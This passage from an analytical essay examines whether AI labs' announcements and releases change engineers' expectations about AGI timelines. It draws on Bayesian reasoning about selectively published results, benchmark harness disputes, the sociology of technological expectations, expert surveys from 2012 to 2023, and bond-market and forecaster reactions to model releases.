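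The engineer can also easily count the same evidence twice. If they double their odds when a lab announces a model, their probability rises from 20% to 33%. If the release then only confirms what the announcement led them to expect, it adds very little, and news coverage of the release adds even less. They should stay near 33%, but doubling their odds again at the release would take them to 50%. The release should change their estimate only to the extent that the model is better or worse than they expected.

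### When a lab announces only its successes

The calculation changes if the lab made several attempts and published selectively. Suppose it made ten independent attempts at striking results, each with the same 80% chance of success if AGI is near and 40% if it is not, and announced only the successes. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.2¹⁰, or almost exactly 100%, if AGI is near, and 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or about 99.4%, if it is not. Because the engineer would almost certainly hear of a success either way, the likelihood ratio is only 1.006, and their probability that AGI is near should rise from 20% to just 20.1%.

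The full record of the ten attempts would be very informative. Each success doubles the odds that AGI is near, and each failure divides them by 3, because an attempt has a 20% chance of failing if AGI is near and a 60% chance if it isn't.

| Successes in ten attempts | Likelihood ratio | Engineer's belief, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 28.4 | 88% |
| 7 | 4.7 | 54% |
| 6 | 0.79 | 16% |
| 5 | 0.13 | 3% |

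In all four cases the lab could truthfully put out the same announcement of one striking success.

These swings are much larger than real ones should be, because they depend on the attempts being independent. Ten attempts with the same model tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, ten attempts would be no different from one, and the likelihood ratio would go back to 2. Most real cases are somewhere between full independence and always succeeding or failing together. Outsiders also usually don't know how many attempts a lab made. An engineer who thought one attempt and ten were equally likely should move from 20% to about 24%.

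A company can also choose among test settings. OpenAI was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games, and reported in July 2026 that changing two settings had tripled them. One setting let the model keep its earlier reasoning from move to move, and the other let it condense a long history instead of losing it. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official test software, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels with OpenAI's software. These settings are sensible for a system that has to remember what it has tried, and OpenAI explained them openly. But a company that can try many settings and report only the best result has the same advantage as a lab with ten attempts.

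### What makes a claim worth more

The most direct fix is to publish the number of attempts. OpenAI labelled GPT-2's most famous sample, a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, as the best of ten tries, so readers could tell that the typical output was worse. ARC Prize similarly published o3's counts of 6 and 1,024 attempts per puzzle.

ARC Prize tested the public o3 at its highest setting on 100 puzzles. The model returned answers to only 37 before it failed or ran out of time, and 82% of those answers were right. That figure was close to the December record, but ARC Prize kept it off its leaderboard because the puzzles o3 finished first tended to be the easier ones. Counting the 63 missing puzzles as failures would lower the score to about 30%.

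Open access is a stronger remedy, because outsiders can then make their own attempts and count the failures. Hofstadter needed only a few sentences to find a weakness in Google's translation system that the company's averages did not reveal. However, access to a model does not include access to its training history. Google declined to tell Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models its main sources of new human-written training data, according to the center's *Google Transparency Report*. Someone who tests a released model may therefore be unable to tell whether it solved a new problem or had been trained on very similar ones.

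Outside tests with secret questions deal with part of that problem. ARC Prize counts a score as verified only if it ran the test itself on hidden puzzles. It lists most other scores on a separate community leaderboard, with a warning that it can't confirm self-reported ones.

Even a verified score depends on the conditions of the test. When GPT-6 Astra launched in September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gave the model's score on ARC-AGI-3 as 99.9%, while ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* led with 62.7%. The test consists of games whose players get no instructions and have to work out the goal by exploring. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people could solve every one. The lower score came from ARC Prize's standard software, which is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The higher score came from software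 with OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's memory.

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) overstates the role of the harness, the software around a model, since the model had to solve the games in either setup. ARC Prize more helpfully treats the two scores as answers to different questions. An engineer can use the 62.7% score to compare companies and the 99.9% score to judge what Astra can do with good tools. Constantin also reported that ARC Prize had revised five of its figures after the launch, so outside testers' results need checking too.

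Companies also choose who sees a model first. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus, who has criticised the labs' claims for years, complained that enthusiasts had received early access and skeptics had not. He still accepted that Astra looked like a genuine advance, and disputed only that it was AGI. His complaint matters most for the first days after a launch, when other engineers have to rely mostly on early testers' impressions. OpenAI opened Astra to paying users within days, so skeptics could then try it themselves.

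### Google DeepMind's two accounts of its own progress

Some company statements give a reason to expect AGI later, so engineers can't simply discount everything companies publish as promotion. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", meaning that AI had not noticeably sped up the whole process of developing new AI. It also reported that AI had automated some parts of the work while people remained involved.

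Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief, gave a different impression in an interview published on November 29. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing abilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The lab had launched four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, reported that Kavukcuoglu had told the *Financial Times* that AI systems were helping researchers design and debug their successors, but had not claimed that the process ran by itself.

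Both statements could be true. Suppose writing code takes 30% of the time needed to develop a model, and AI halves the coding time. The whole project then takes 15% less time. A manager could honestly call that a major factor in a faster release schedule, while a researcher looking at a noisy measure of progress might find no significant change. This is consistent with the figures in the October report, in which AI was writing more than 75% of the lab's production code but about 88% of code changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

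The two statements also had different purposes. A company that wants investors to expect AGI soon has a reason to report that AI is speeding up its research, so a report of no speed-up is hard to dismiss as salesmanship. But Google reported little acceleration in a safety report assessing whether its model had become dangerous enough to require extra precautions, and that finding was convenient in that context. Kavukcuoglu made the November statement to a financial newspaper, in a year when Google's parent company planned to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure.

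Engineers had a reason to push their timelines back if they saw only the October finding, but to bring them forward if they saw only the interview. The measurements in The News International's article on the interview came from the October report. Apart from the newer Gemini 4 models, which engineers could judge by using them, the new information in November was mainly Kavukcuoglu's opinion of what had caused the progress.

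## How promises about a technology gain force

A company's statement can have large effects even if it proves very little. An investor who reads that AI is speeding up research at Google DeepMind may invest more in its parent company, which may use the money to buy the computers that make the statement true. The sociology of expectations is the study of how promises about a technology attract money, people and commitment. Researchers in this field mostly study what a promise leads people to do rather than whether it was accurate.

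### From promise to requirement

Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, argued that people in research and industry turn promises into requirements. The process has roughly four steps:

1. Someone promises that a technology will do something valuable, and the promise attracts the attention of managers, funders and other researchers.
2. People who take the promise seriously turn it into an agenda, a list of problems they must solve before it can come true.
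3. The agenda becomes a requirement. Researchers have to show progress on those problems, and rival organisations have to work on them too or explain why they don't.
4. Money and staff follow, and sponsors tolerate disappointing results for a while because the goal still seems worth reaching. Any progress supports new promises.

A promise can have this effect even if nobody believes it. A research director who thinks a technology is overrated may still fund it because a competitor has, and because missing it would be a worse mistake than wasting some money.

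Van Lente studied the process at three scales. At the chemical company AKZO, expectations protected a single research project and shaped its agenda. In membrane technology, a community formed around something that did not yet exist. The largest case was the worldwide race to develop high-definition television, in which Japan and Europe each backed its own analogue system. Digital television later made both systems obsolete and eventually gave viewers the sharper pictures.

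Promises matter most in the early years of a technology. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) points out that someone has to keep investing before anyone has shown that a technology is useful. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006), the best-known overview of the field, treats expectations as a cause of technical change as well as a description of it, because a promise that attracts investment, talented people and public approval is more likely to come true.

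### Moore's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip company Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for at least ten years. Mollick (2006) explains that Moore's reasoning was economic. Packing more components onto a chip made each one cheaper, until defects in the silicon ruined too many chips. Moore plotted the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component over several years, found that it had doubled annually, and extended the line through his five data points to predict 65,000 components in 1975.

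The forecast then became a target. Companies set production goals by it, and meeting the goals seemed to confirm it. Intel could not keep up the pace alone, because it needed other companies to develop materials and manufacturing equipment in time. According to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (Lécuyer, 2020), Moore and his closest associates therefore promoted the law throughout the industry and set up national and international roadmaps that fixed the direction and speed of development. According to a passage attributed to Disco and van der Meulen in a 2009 blog post, laboratories worked harder when they were about to miss the predicted figure, makers of calculators and compact disc players used the law to decide whether to develop products for chips that did not exist yet, and governments offered subsidies to firms in danger of falling behind.

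The law even affected when researchers chose to start work. A robotics specialist interviewed for *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (Galanos, 2023) said that people used to discuss postponing long computations until faster machines arrived. Suppose a calculation would take eight years on today's computer, and computers double in speed every two years. A researcher who waits two years and buys a new machine needs only four more years, and finishes two years before a colleague who started at once.

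Moore's law is the standard example of a self-fulfilling prophecy, but Mollick shows that it seemed so accurate partly because people kept revising it. In 1975 Moore changed the doubling time to about two years. He expected the slowdown to come gradually by 1980, after a new kind of memory chip had used up the gains from clever design. Those chips failed because natural background radiation disturbed them, and the slowdown came almost immediately. The industry was committed to the trend, but its commitment could not make the chips work. A later popular version of the law had chip performance doubling every eighteen months.

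Sociologists who use Moore's law as their model of how promises gain force have chosen an unusually successful promise. MIT Technology Review's *Great Expectations* called it a "magnificent exception" to innovators' generally poor management of expectations.

### AGI and spending on computing power

AI companies also plan by a trend. In January 2020, OpenAI researchers reported that a language model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly as developers increase its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. Labs could then estimate what a larger investment would buy, much as chip makers could with Moore's law. But the trend was about predicting text, and most researchers in the 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence doubted the further promise that it leads to AGI.

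Sam Altman turned the promise into a requirement in his September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*. He wrote that superintelligence might be only "a few thousand days" away and argued that the world had to make computing power abundant, which would take a lot of energy and chips. He warned that otherwise people would fight wars over AI and mostly the rich would use it. Four months later, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years, and mentioned AGI as one of its purposes. Rivals then had to match the spending or explain to shareholders why they had not. Alphabet's infrastructure plans for 2026 are consistent with this pressure.

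It is hard to tell how much investment in AI was motivated by AGI. Data centres built for AI run products that customers already pay for, so a company that thought AGI was a century away could still have good reasons to build them. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) also reports that private investment in AI was about 18 times higher in 2022 than in 2013. Nearly all of that growth came before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

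### The future in two chief executives' essays

Some promises describe a whole society as well as a technology. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, who study the politics of science, introduced the term "sociotechnical imaginary" for a shared picture of a good future that people think science and technology can bring about. Powerful institutions support this picture and repeat it in public. Jasanoff and Kim's early work compared nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. The date a reactor is due to open is an expectation, while the imaginary is the picture of the prosperous, modern country the reactor will help build.

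Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, applied the idea to AI companies through a close reading of Altman's essay and Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, which appeared within weeks of each other. Barkett found that both authors take the same rhetorical steps:

- They distance themselves from hype before making enormous predictions. Amodei criticises AI leaders who talk like prophets, and goes on to predict the defeat of most diseases and a doubling of the human lifespan.
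- They present AI as the next stage of history. Altman moves from the Stone Age through the Agricultural and Industrial Ages to the Intelligence Age. Amodei writes that AI will bring humanity faster to where it "was already headed".
- They admit risks without letting them change the conclusion. Altman compares jobs that AI may replace to that of the lamplighter, which nobody now wishes to have.
- They make their companies seem necessary without presenting them as businesses. Neither essay mentions competitors, revenue or obligations to investors, and Amodei names Anthropic only twice.

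Altman uses about a thousand words and states his predictions flatly, in what Barkett calls the manner of a prophet. Amodei's essay is about ten times as long and reads more like a scientific argument, with estimates, qualifications and a list of five limits on what intelligence can achieve, such as the speed of physical experiments. Barkett argues that because the two rivals produced the same structure despite their different styles, the structure must come partly from their companies' position.

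The essays are less alike than this suggests. As evidence that Altman distances himself from hype, Barkett cites a sentence conceding that AI will not be "an entirely positive story", but that sentence is about risk. Barkett also holds that Amodei's caveats don't narrow his claims, but Amodei uses his five limits to reject the idea that powerful AI would transform the world within days. He settles on 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years, which is still extraordinary but far less than he might have claimed. Two essays also can't establish that the companies' position produced the style. Barkett would need to compare them with a similar company whose leader writes differently, and acknowledges that there isn't one.

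### Deep hype

Ordinary hype tends to be short-lived. Its promoters persuade investors that they must act quickly or miss an opportunity, expectations rise, and disappointment often follows. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) proposed the term "deep hype" for promises that last much longer because nobody can check them now. These promises are about transforming civilisation, but they leave open what the technology is, what people will use it for, when it will arrive and what it will be worth. A company that fails to deliver a promised new kind of insulin has few ways to recover, but one that promises AGI can change the date, the definition or the expected benefits and continue.

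Belsunces Gonçalves attributes much of the force of promises about technology to venture capital, which funds young companies that may not make a profit for years in the hope that a few will grow enormously. Investors can back such a company without believing it will probably succeed, since even a 2% chance of returning 100 times the stake gives an expected return of twice the stake. Large investments in AGI companies are therefore weak evidence that the investors expect AGI.

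The idea of deep hype helps explain how announcements could preserve belief in AGI after a predicted year has passed. Greg Brockman's description of AGI as a "spiritual concept" fits this idea well, but the dates Demis Hassabis and Altman have given fit it badly because anyone can check whether they are met, even if people will argue about the definition of AGI. Belsunces Gonçalves also assumes from the start that AGI lacks "technical feasibility", so the analysis can't show that the promise is false. Scientists working honestly on a distant and uncertain goal would also make promises that nobody could check for years.

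### Researchers as a source of hype

The people who hear the companies' promises often make promises themselves. Galanos interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain between 2017 and 2019, when AI was attracting great public attention but large language models were not yet widely known. Many thought hype could harm their research by raising expectations, hopeful or fearful, that it could not meet. Many also admitted having to exaggerate slightly to win funding.

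One interviewee, who worked on robotics and virtual environments, described a psychologist's proposal to use a small desktop robot with autistic children. Colleagues had warned the psychologist not to promise speech recognition, because the systems of the time did not work on children's voices. But the reviewers would not approve the proposal without it. A construction engineer said reviewers would reject a proposal for "traditional machine learning" because it did not offer AI. In both cases, a promise about the technology had become a requirement for approval, which applicants could meet without believing the promise.

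The interviewees were harder to impress with what companies said. One saw nothing revolutionary in the techniques behind IBM's Watson, which beat human champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. In this interviewee's view, IBM simply had the money and collaborators to combine these techniques on a scale that universities could not afford. Another thought that disappointment with driverless cars would soon deflate the claims about AI, and expected progress to slow. That forecast was wrong about AI as a whole, since ChatGPT and a much larger boom followed within a few years. Most of the sceptics in Galanos's chapter on promises had worked in the field for at least 20 years and could remember earlier disappointments, so younger engineers may respond to companies differently.

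Earlier waves of promise, from about 1960 to 1975 and from 1980 to 1990, ended in what researchers call "AI winters", when funders lost confidence. The usual British account blames the first winter on a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973. A retired researcher who was in Edinburgh at the time told Galanos that people exaggerate the report's effect. In this researcher's view, rival groups within AI undermined each other, and many made honest predictions about problems that turned out to be much harder than they looked. Some thought they could solve computer vision in a summer.

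The British government resumed funding AI in the 1980s, partly in response to a large Japanese programme, but called it "intelligent knowledge-based systems" because AI still had a bad reputation. One of Galanos's interviewees took a master's degree in AI in the early 1990s, during the supposed second AI winter, and didn't notice it. Galanos concludes that hype moves from one group or label to another rather than simply rising and fading. Another veteran defended the early predictions as "motivational statements", meant to make people want to take part. Galanos thinks today's promises serve financial and political purposes more than the early ones did.

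Thais places even more of the responsibility on researchers, and defines AI hype as any claim about a system's performance or abilities that lacks rigorous support from experiment or theory. One cause is a test that doesn't measure what its name suggests. In 2019 Google's language model BERT came within three percentage points of untrained people on a test of understanding arguments, but other researchers found that it was relying on cues in the wording. Without those cues it did no better than chance. Money is another cause. Thais cites the Chinese company Baidu, which cheated on a well-known image-recognition test by submitting far more attempts than the rules allowed, and could then advertise a better score.

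Language is a third cause, although Thais's main example is weak. A 2017 DeepMind paper described a Go-playing system as "superhuman" and said it worked "without human knowledge". Thais objects that people had designed the system, but it did play better than any person, and it had learned without records of human games. Thais's definition of hype is also too broad to settle the dispute about AGI. Nobody can show by experiment whether AGI will arrive by 2035, so under this definition a confident forecast either way would count as hype.

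### What engineers come to believe

Barkett analysed two essays but did not study their readers, so the analysis cannot show, for example, whether engineers read Amodei's essay or found it convincing. Barkett accepts this, describing the essays as attempts to spread a vision and leaving other researchers to study whether they succeeded. The essays also could not have influenced the researchers who told O'Donovan and colleagues that AGI was inevitable, because those researchers had answered before either essay appeared. Earlier statements by the same companies may have influenced them.

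Critics of this work can also object that a promise that attracts money may be kept. Elon Musk called self-driving "almost...a solved problem" in 2015, and in 2024 Thais still considered safe and reliable driverless cars out of reach. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) that by November 2026 driverless cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, were giving more than half a million rides a week. Musk's promise was years too early, but investment kept the industry going while such promises looked foolish, and engineers who had expected driverless cars to work eventually were right.

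The sociologists reply that their main claim doesn't depend on what anyone privately believes or on whether the promise is false. They can observe budgets, research agendas and grant applications, which change in response to promises, and these changes partly determine whether the promises come true. Barkett adds that an essay like Amodei's reassures investors and also helps establish the author as someone entitled to speak about humanity's future. Barkett may be right, but showing that readers granted the author this authority would require evidence from them.

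This work gives reasonable support to the premise that the labs' announcements change engineers' beliefs indirectly, through results. Promises bring in money, which pays for computing power and staff. These help to produce better models, and engineers who use the models change their minds. Engineers could come to expect AGI sooner in this way without trusting a chief executive's speech. Announcements and results are therefore not fully separate causes, since earlier announcements helped to fund later results.

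If more computing power makes AGI more likely, a $500 billion plan for data centres is a good reason for an engineer to expect AGI somewhat sooner, provided the money is real. How much sooner depends on what computing power can achieve, which a promise doesn't change.

There is much less evidence that engineers come to believe a company's promises directly, by hearing them. Galanos's interviewees mostly describe discounting such promises, or repeating them for money.

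## Whether belief moves when the labs publish

If the labs' output strengthens belief in AGI, researchers should predict an earlier date for AGI after a major release or result than they did before it. Survey organisers have asked AI specialists for such predictions since the early 1970s, but have rarely asked the same people or used the same definition twice. Many of the surveys are about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) rather than AGI, and each one defines the term.

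### What specialists expected before OpenAI

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 549 experts about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) between November 2012 and May 2013, more than two years before OpenAI was founded. They defined HLMI as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. The median answer among the 170 people who replied was a 10% chance of HLMI by 2022, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075.

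These figures overrepresent enthusiasts. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, pointed out that the largest group of respondents, 72 people, had attended a conference on AGI. Their median date was 2040. The median was 2050 for the 29 respondents from a list of the hundred most-cited AI authors, and also for members of a Greek association of AI researchers.

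Even 2050 means that, before OpenAI had announced anything, many established researchers expected something close to AGI within four decades. In 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel also gave 2050, assuming that AGI arrives this century. The panel's definition leaves out physical work but sets a much higher standard of performance than the earlier one, so expectations may have moved somewhat earlier even though the year is the same.

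Müller and Bostrom also mention the possibility that people tend to predict a date about 25 years ahead whenever they are asked. The median in their own survey was 27 years ahead. If forecasters were only following that habit, their predicted dates would move about a year later each year, whatever the labs published.

### Six years of almost no change

In the spring of 2016, AI Impacts and its collaborators asked a stricter question of researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. HLMI now meant that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast of the 352 respondents gave this a 50% chance by 2061.

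Over the next few years, Google researchers published the Transformer, newspapers reported that Google's AI had built an AI better than any made by people, and OpenAI withheld GPT-2 for fear of misuse. In late 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed authors from the same two conferences for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). The 296 respondents with usable forecasts gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060.

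The two surveys are not strictly comparable. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that Zhang and colleagues reworded many questions, including the definition of HLMI. Their definition required machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, which is easier than doing every task. Researchers should predict an earlier date for an easier target, so those who gave almost the same date may have become slightly more pessimistic.

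Zhang and colleagues had a better test, because they also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016. They could match 49 of them individually, and gave them the original definition. This group's combined forecast moved from 2062 to 2076. The change was not statistically significant with so few people, but it doesn't support the idea that three years of results from the labs had led researchers to expect AGI sooner.

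The same researchers did respond to progress on narrower tasks. In 2016 respondents gave AI a 50% chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059; in 2019 the date was 2034. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Transformer-based language models may explain the change. So researchers could become much more optimistic about writing, the skill closest to the new results, without becoming more optimistic about machines that do everything.

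AI Impacts repeated its survey with 738 researchers in the summer of 2022. By then, OpenAI had also released GPT-3, which could write passable essays and simple computer programs. The researchers' combined forecast for HLMI was 2060, one year earlier than in 2016.

Small movements like this mean very little. Survey organisers get a combined date by fitting a curve to each person's answers and then merging the curves. Both steps require judgement, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the 2016 answers with a different method and got 2058 instead of 2061. That three-year difference is bigger than the change between the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

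### After ChatGPT

AI Impacts ran its next survey in October 2023, eleven months after the release of ChatGPT. Grace and colleagues report that the forecast date for HLMI fell to 2047.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012/13 (Müller and Bostrom; easier definition) | 170 | 2040 | 27 |
| 2016 (AI Impacts) | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2019 (Zhang and colleagues; easier definition) | 296 | 2060 | 41 |
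| 2022 (AI Impacts) | 738 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 (AI Impacts) | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |

The drop doesn't seem to come from a change in who answered. AI Impacts had expanded its invitations from two publication venues to six, but Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the four new venues held similar opinions to those from the original two. The wording can't explain the drop either. In both years, half the respondents gave a probability for each of several fixed dates, and the other half gave a date for each of several fixed probabilities. Respondents given fixed dates expect to wait about twice as long, but even they expected a shorter wait in 2023 than the whole sample had in 2022.

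The size of the change is less certain than its direction. Grace and colleagues asked a separate group when machines would be able to do every occupation, which they call full automation of labour. That date moved from 2164 to 2116. It is hard to see why machines that could do every task in 2047, the HLMI date, could not do every occupation until 69 years later. Every survey has shown a gap of more than sixty years, and Grace and colleagues do not know why. One difference is that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Another is that people who answered the occupation question had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and tried to think of one that machines would take over last, which may have made them picture the hardest cases.

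Researchers' predicted date for the full automation of occupations has also moved in both directions. It was 2136 in the 2016 survey, moved back 28 years to 2164 in 2022, and later came forward 48 years to 2116. A survey that asked only about occupations would have shown researchers growing more pessimistic between 2016 and 2022.

Forecasts for particular tasks changed much less. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both 2022 and 2023, researchers moved 21 earlier and 11 later, and the average change was one year. Dates in the near future can't move earlier by as much, but the contrast suggests that researchers revised their view of AI as a whole more than their view of any one skill. A chatbot that could attempt almost any request might have that effect.

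After ChatGPT, OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-4 in March 2023. That year, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that AI could cause human extinction. Governments began to discuss regulation. Because researchers could try new systems and read alarming statements within the same few months, the survey can't separate the effects of the two.

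AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and in October 2025 promised the results "soon", but it does not appear to have published them by early December 2026. The published results of the best series of surveys therefore stop before reasoning models, capable coding agents and AI's recent advances in mathematics. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel covers part of this later period, and its experts raised their forecast of AI's impact only slightly over nine months.

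### Forecasters and investors around 30 releases

A yearly survey is too infrequent to show what people thought just before and just after a particular release. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) uses forecasts and prices that change daily. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model.

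Andrews and Farboodi took forecasts from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions into one. More than 1,900 people had predicted when a single system would pass a demanding conversation test, show general robotic skills and score well on tests of knowledge. They compared the median predicted date 15 trading days before each release with that 15 trading days after. The median moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13.

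Thirty tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 58% of the time, so there is no sign that releases regularly bring the forecast closer. Forecasters may still have paid attention to the releases. If they had already allowed for the progress they expected, only surprises should have moved them, and good and bad surprises should roughly balance over many releases. The even split is evidence only against the stronger idea that every release increases belief in AGI.

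The count also leaves out how far the forecast moved. To tell whether releases move it more than ordinary news, one would have to compare these periods with periods without releases. That is nearly impossible for 2025, because 16 of the four companies' 30 release dates fell in that year, and almost every trading day was within 15 trading days of a release.

Andrews and Farboodi used the forecasts mainly to sort releases into good and bad news about the speed of progress. They did this to study bond yields, the returns investors get for lending to the American government. Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases that brought the Metaculus date forward. Over 15 days, random dates from the same years would produce a change that large less than 1% of the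 time, even after correcting for testing many bonds at once. The evidence is weaker over 30 days, and yields did not change significantly around the other 13 releases.

The result is good evidence that investors reacted to something, but it is hard to say what they came to believe. Yields fell, whereas in standard theory the expectation of faster growth should raise interest rates, because people who expect to be much richer save less. Andrews and Farboodi consider several explanations, including that investors expected the gains from AI to go to wealthy people who save a large share of their income, or that they expected stronger growth to make government debt safer. Neither the main American share index nor Nvidia, the chip maker, moved consistently in price around the releases, which is odd if investors were simply becoming more enthusiastic about AI.

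Another Metaculus forecast, of whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, makes it less clear which releases were bad news. The probability rose around ten of the 30 releases, fell around two and stayed flat around the rest. It rose by half a percentage point on average even around the 13 releases that had pushed the main forecast later. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that those 13 may have been less-good news rather than bad news. But the probability was climbing steeply for much of that time, so it would also have risen in many periods without a release. Nearly all the rises came in the first year, because the probability stayed above 95% from the autumn of 2023.

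Investors and Metaculus users are also imperfect stand-ins for engineers. Bond investors care about growth, inflation and government debt, and may buy because they expect other investors to buy. Metaculus users choose to spend their spare time forecasting, and their forecasts have shifted at different times from researchers' forecasts. Their probability of human-level AI by 2040 climbed steeply between January and June 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey that summer still gave a date for human-level AI within a year of the one from the 2016 survey.

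### Individuals who explained their updates

Some people have published their estimates before and after a release, along with their reasons. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* in August 2025, soon after OpenAI released GPT-5. Greenblatt had begun the year with a 25% probability that AI would be able to automate all AI research and development by the start of 2029. By August that had fallen to 15%, and the probability for the start of 2033 had fallen from 50% to 45%.

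Progress had sped up on time horizons, a measure Greenblatt relied on heavily. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. According to the independent evaluator METR, time horizons had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024. But Greenblatt had thought much faster progress quite plausible, with models managing eight-hour tasks by then, and that hadn't happened. By Bayes' rule, a fall from 25% to 15% means treating the year's evidence as about half as likely if full automation was coming by 2029 as if it wasn't.

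Greenblatt's title gives GPT-5 too much credit. When a reader asked whether one model deserved such a reaction, he replied in the Redwood Research comments that the change in his views "isn't mostly from GPT-5" and that he had used the release as an occasion to write up the year. Someone who saw only the dates would have concluded that the release caused the change.

Anthropic's own forecast did not persuade Greenblatt. In March 2025 the company told the US government that it expected, by late 2026 or early 2027, AI systems that matched Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt worked out what that would require and explained why it looked unlikely.

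Programmers changed their minds more dramatically that winter. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls that people in the industry were gloomy in October 2025. That month, the programmer and OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought they would need another decade. Two months later, after trying new coding agents, he wrote, "I've never felt this much behind as a programmer." According to Wiblin, tens of thousands of other programmers reacted similarly in December to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, because they could finally leave it to do substantial projects alone.

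This is the closest thing to evidence about ordinary developers, and a product they could use at work changed their minds. Published measurements had apparently done much less. Wiblin points to an index by the research group Epoch AI, which combines about 40 tests and had been rising two to three times faster since September 2024. Many people stayed pessimistic for a year during that faster rise. Wiblin also observes that moods about AI have swung since 2021 "somewhat independently of the underlying technical reality". But Wiblin's picture of programmers comes from their online posts, and the most excited programmers are likely to post the most. A programmer can also be amazed by a coding agent without expecting AGI any sooner.

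The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his position more slowly, but eventually by a lot. In a June 2025 essay, he argued that companies struggled to get humanlike work out of language models because of gaps in the models' abilities, not because managers were slow to adopt them. Earlier in 2026, he would still have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), published in November, he expects it by 2030 and possibly as early as 2027.

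One of Patel's reasons is AI's progress in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can verify an answer and so help to train the next model. Patel thinks much of AI research is similar enough to these fields for AI to master it soon. Another reason is an assessment by METR, whose staff had spent three months inside Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Patel also mentions three months of arguing about the question with other people. The labs had produced the mathematical proofs and given METR's staff access, but Patel does not cite an executive's prediction as a reason.

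Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many people were reconsidering their timelines in response to METR's report, and devoted part of the article to the many who remained sceptical. One reader who used AI at work every day told Patel that "this is not what I am seeing at all" (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, 2026). Patel replied that today's systems do lack basic learning abilities, which limits what they can do in ordinary office jobs, but that the essay was about AI research.

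People can also look at the same evidence and reach very different forecasts. Later that month Patel hosted the researchers Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo for *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029 through rapid self-improvement, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Both had followed the labs' work closely for years, so their disagreement must come mostly from how they interpret it.

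### Mathematicians in October 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published AI-written papers on 372 open problems from across mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that the papers fully solved 63% of the problems and settled special cases of another 27%. OpenAI supplied a complete computer-checkable proof for 42% of them. Within days, it withdrew three of the papers and repaired 14.

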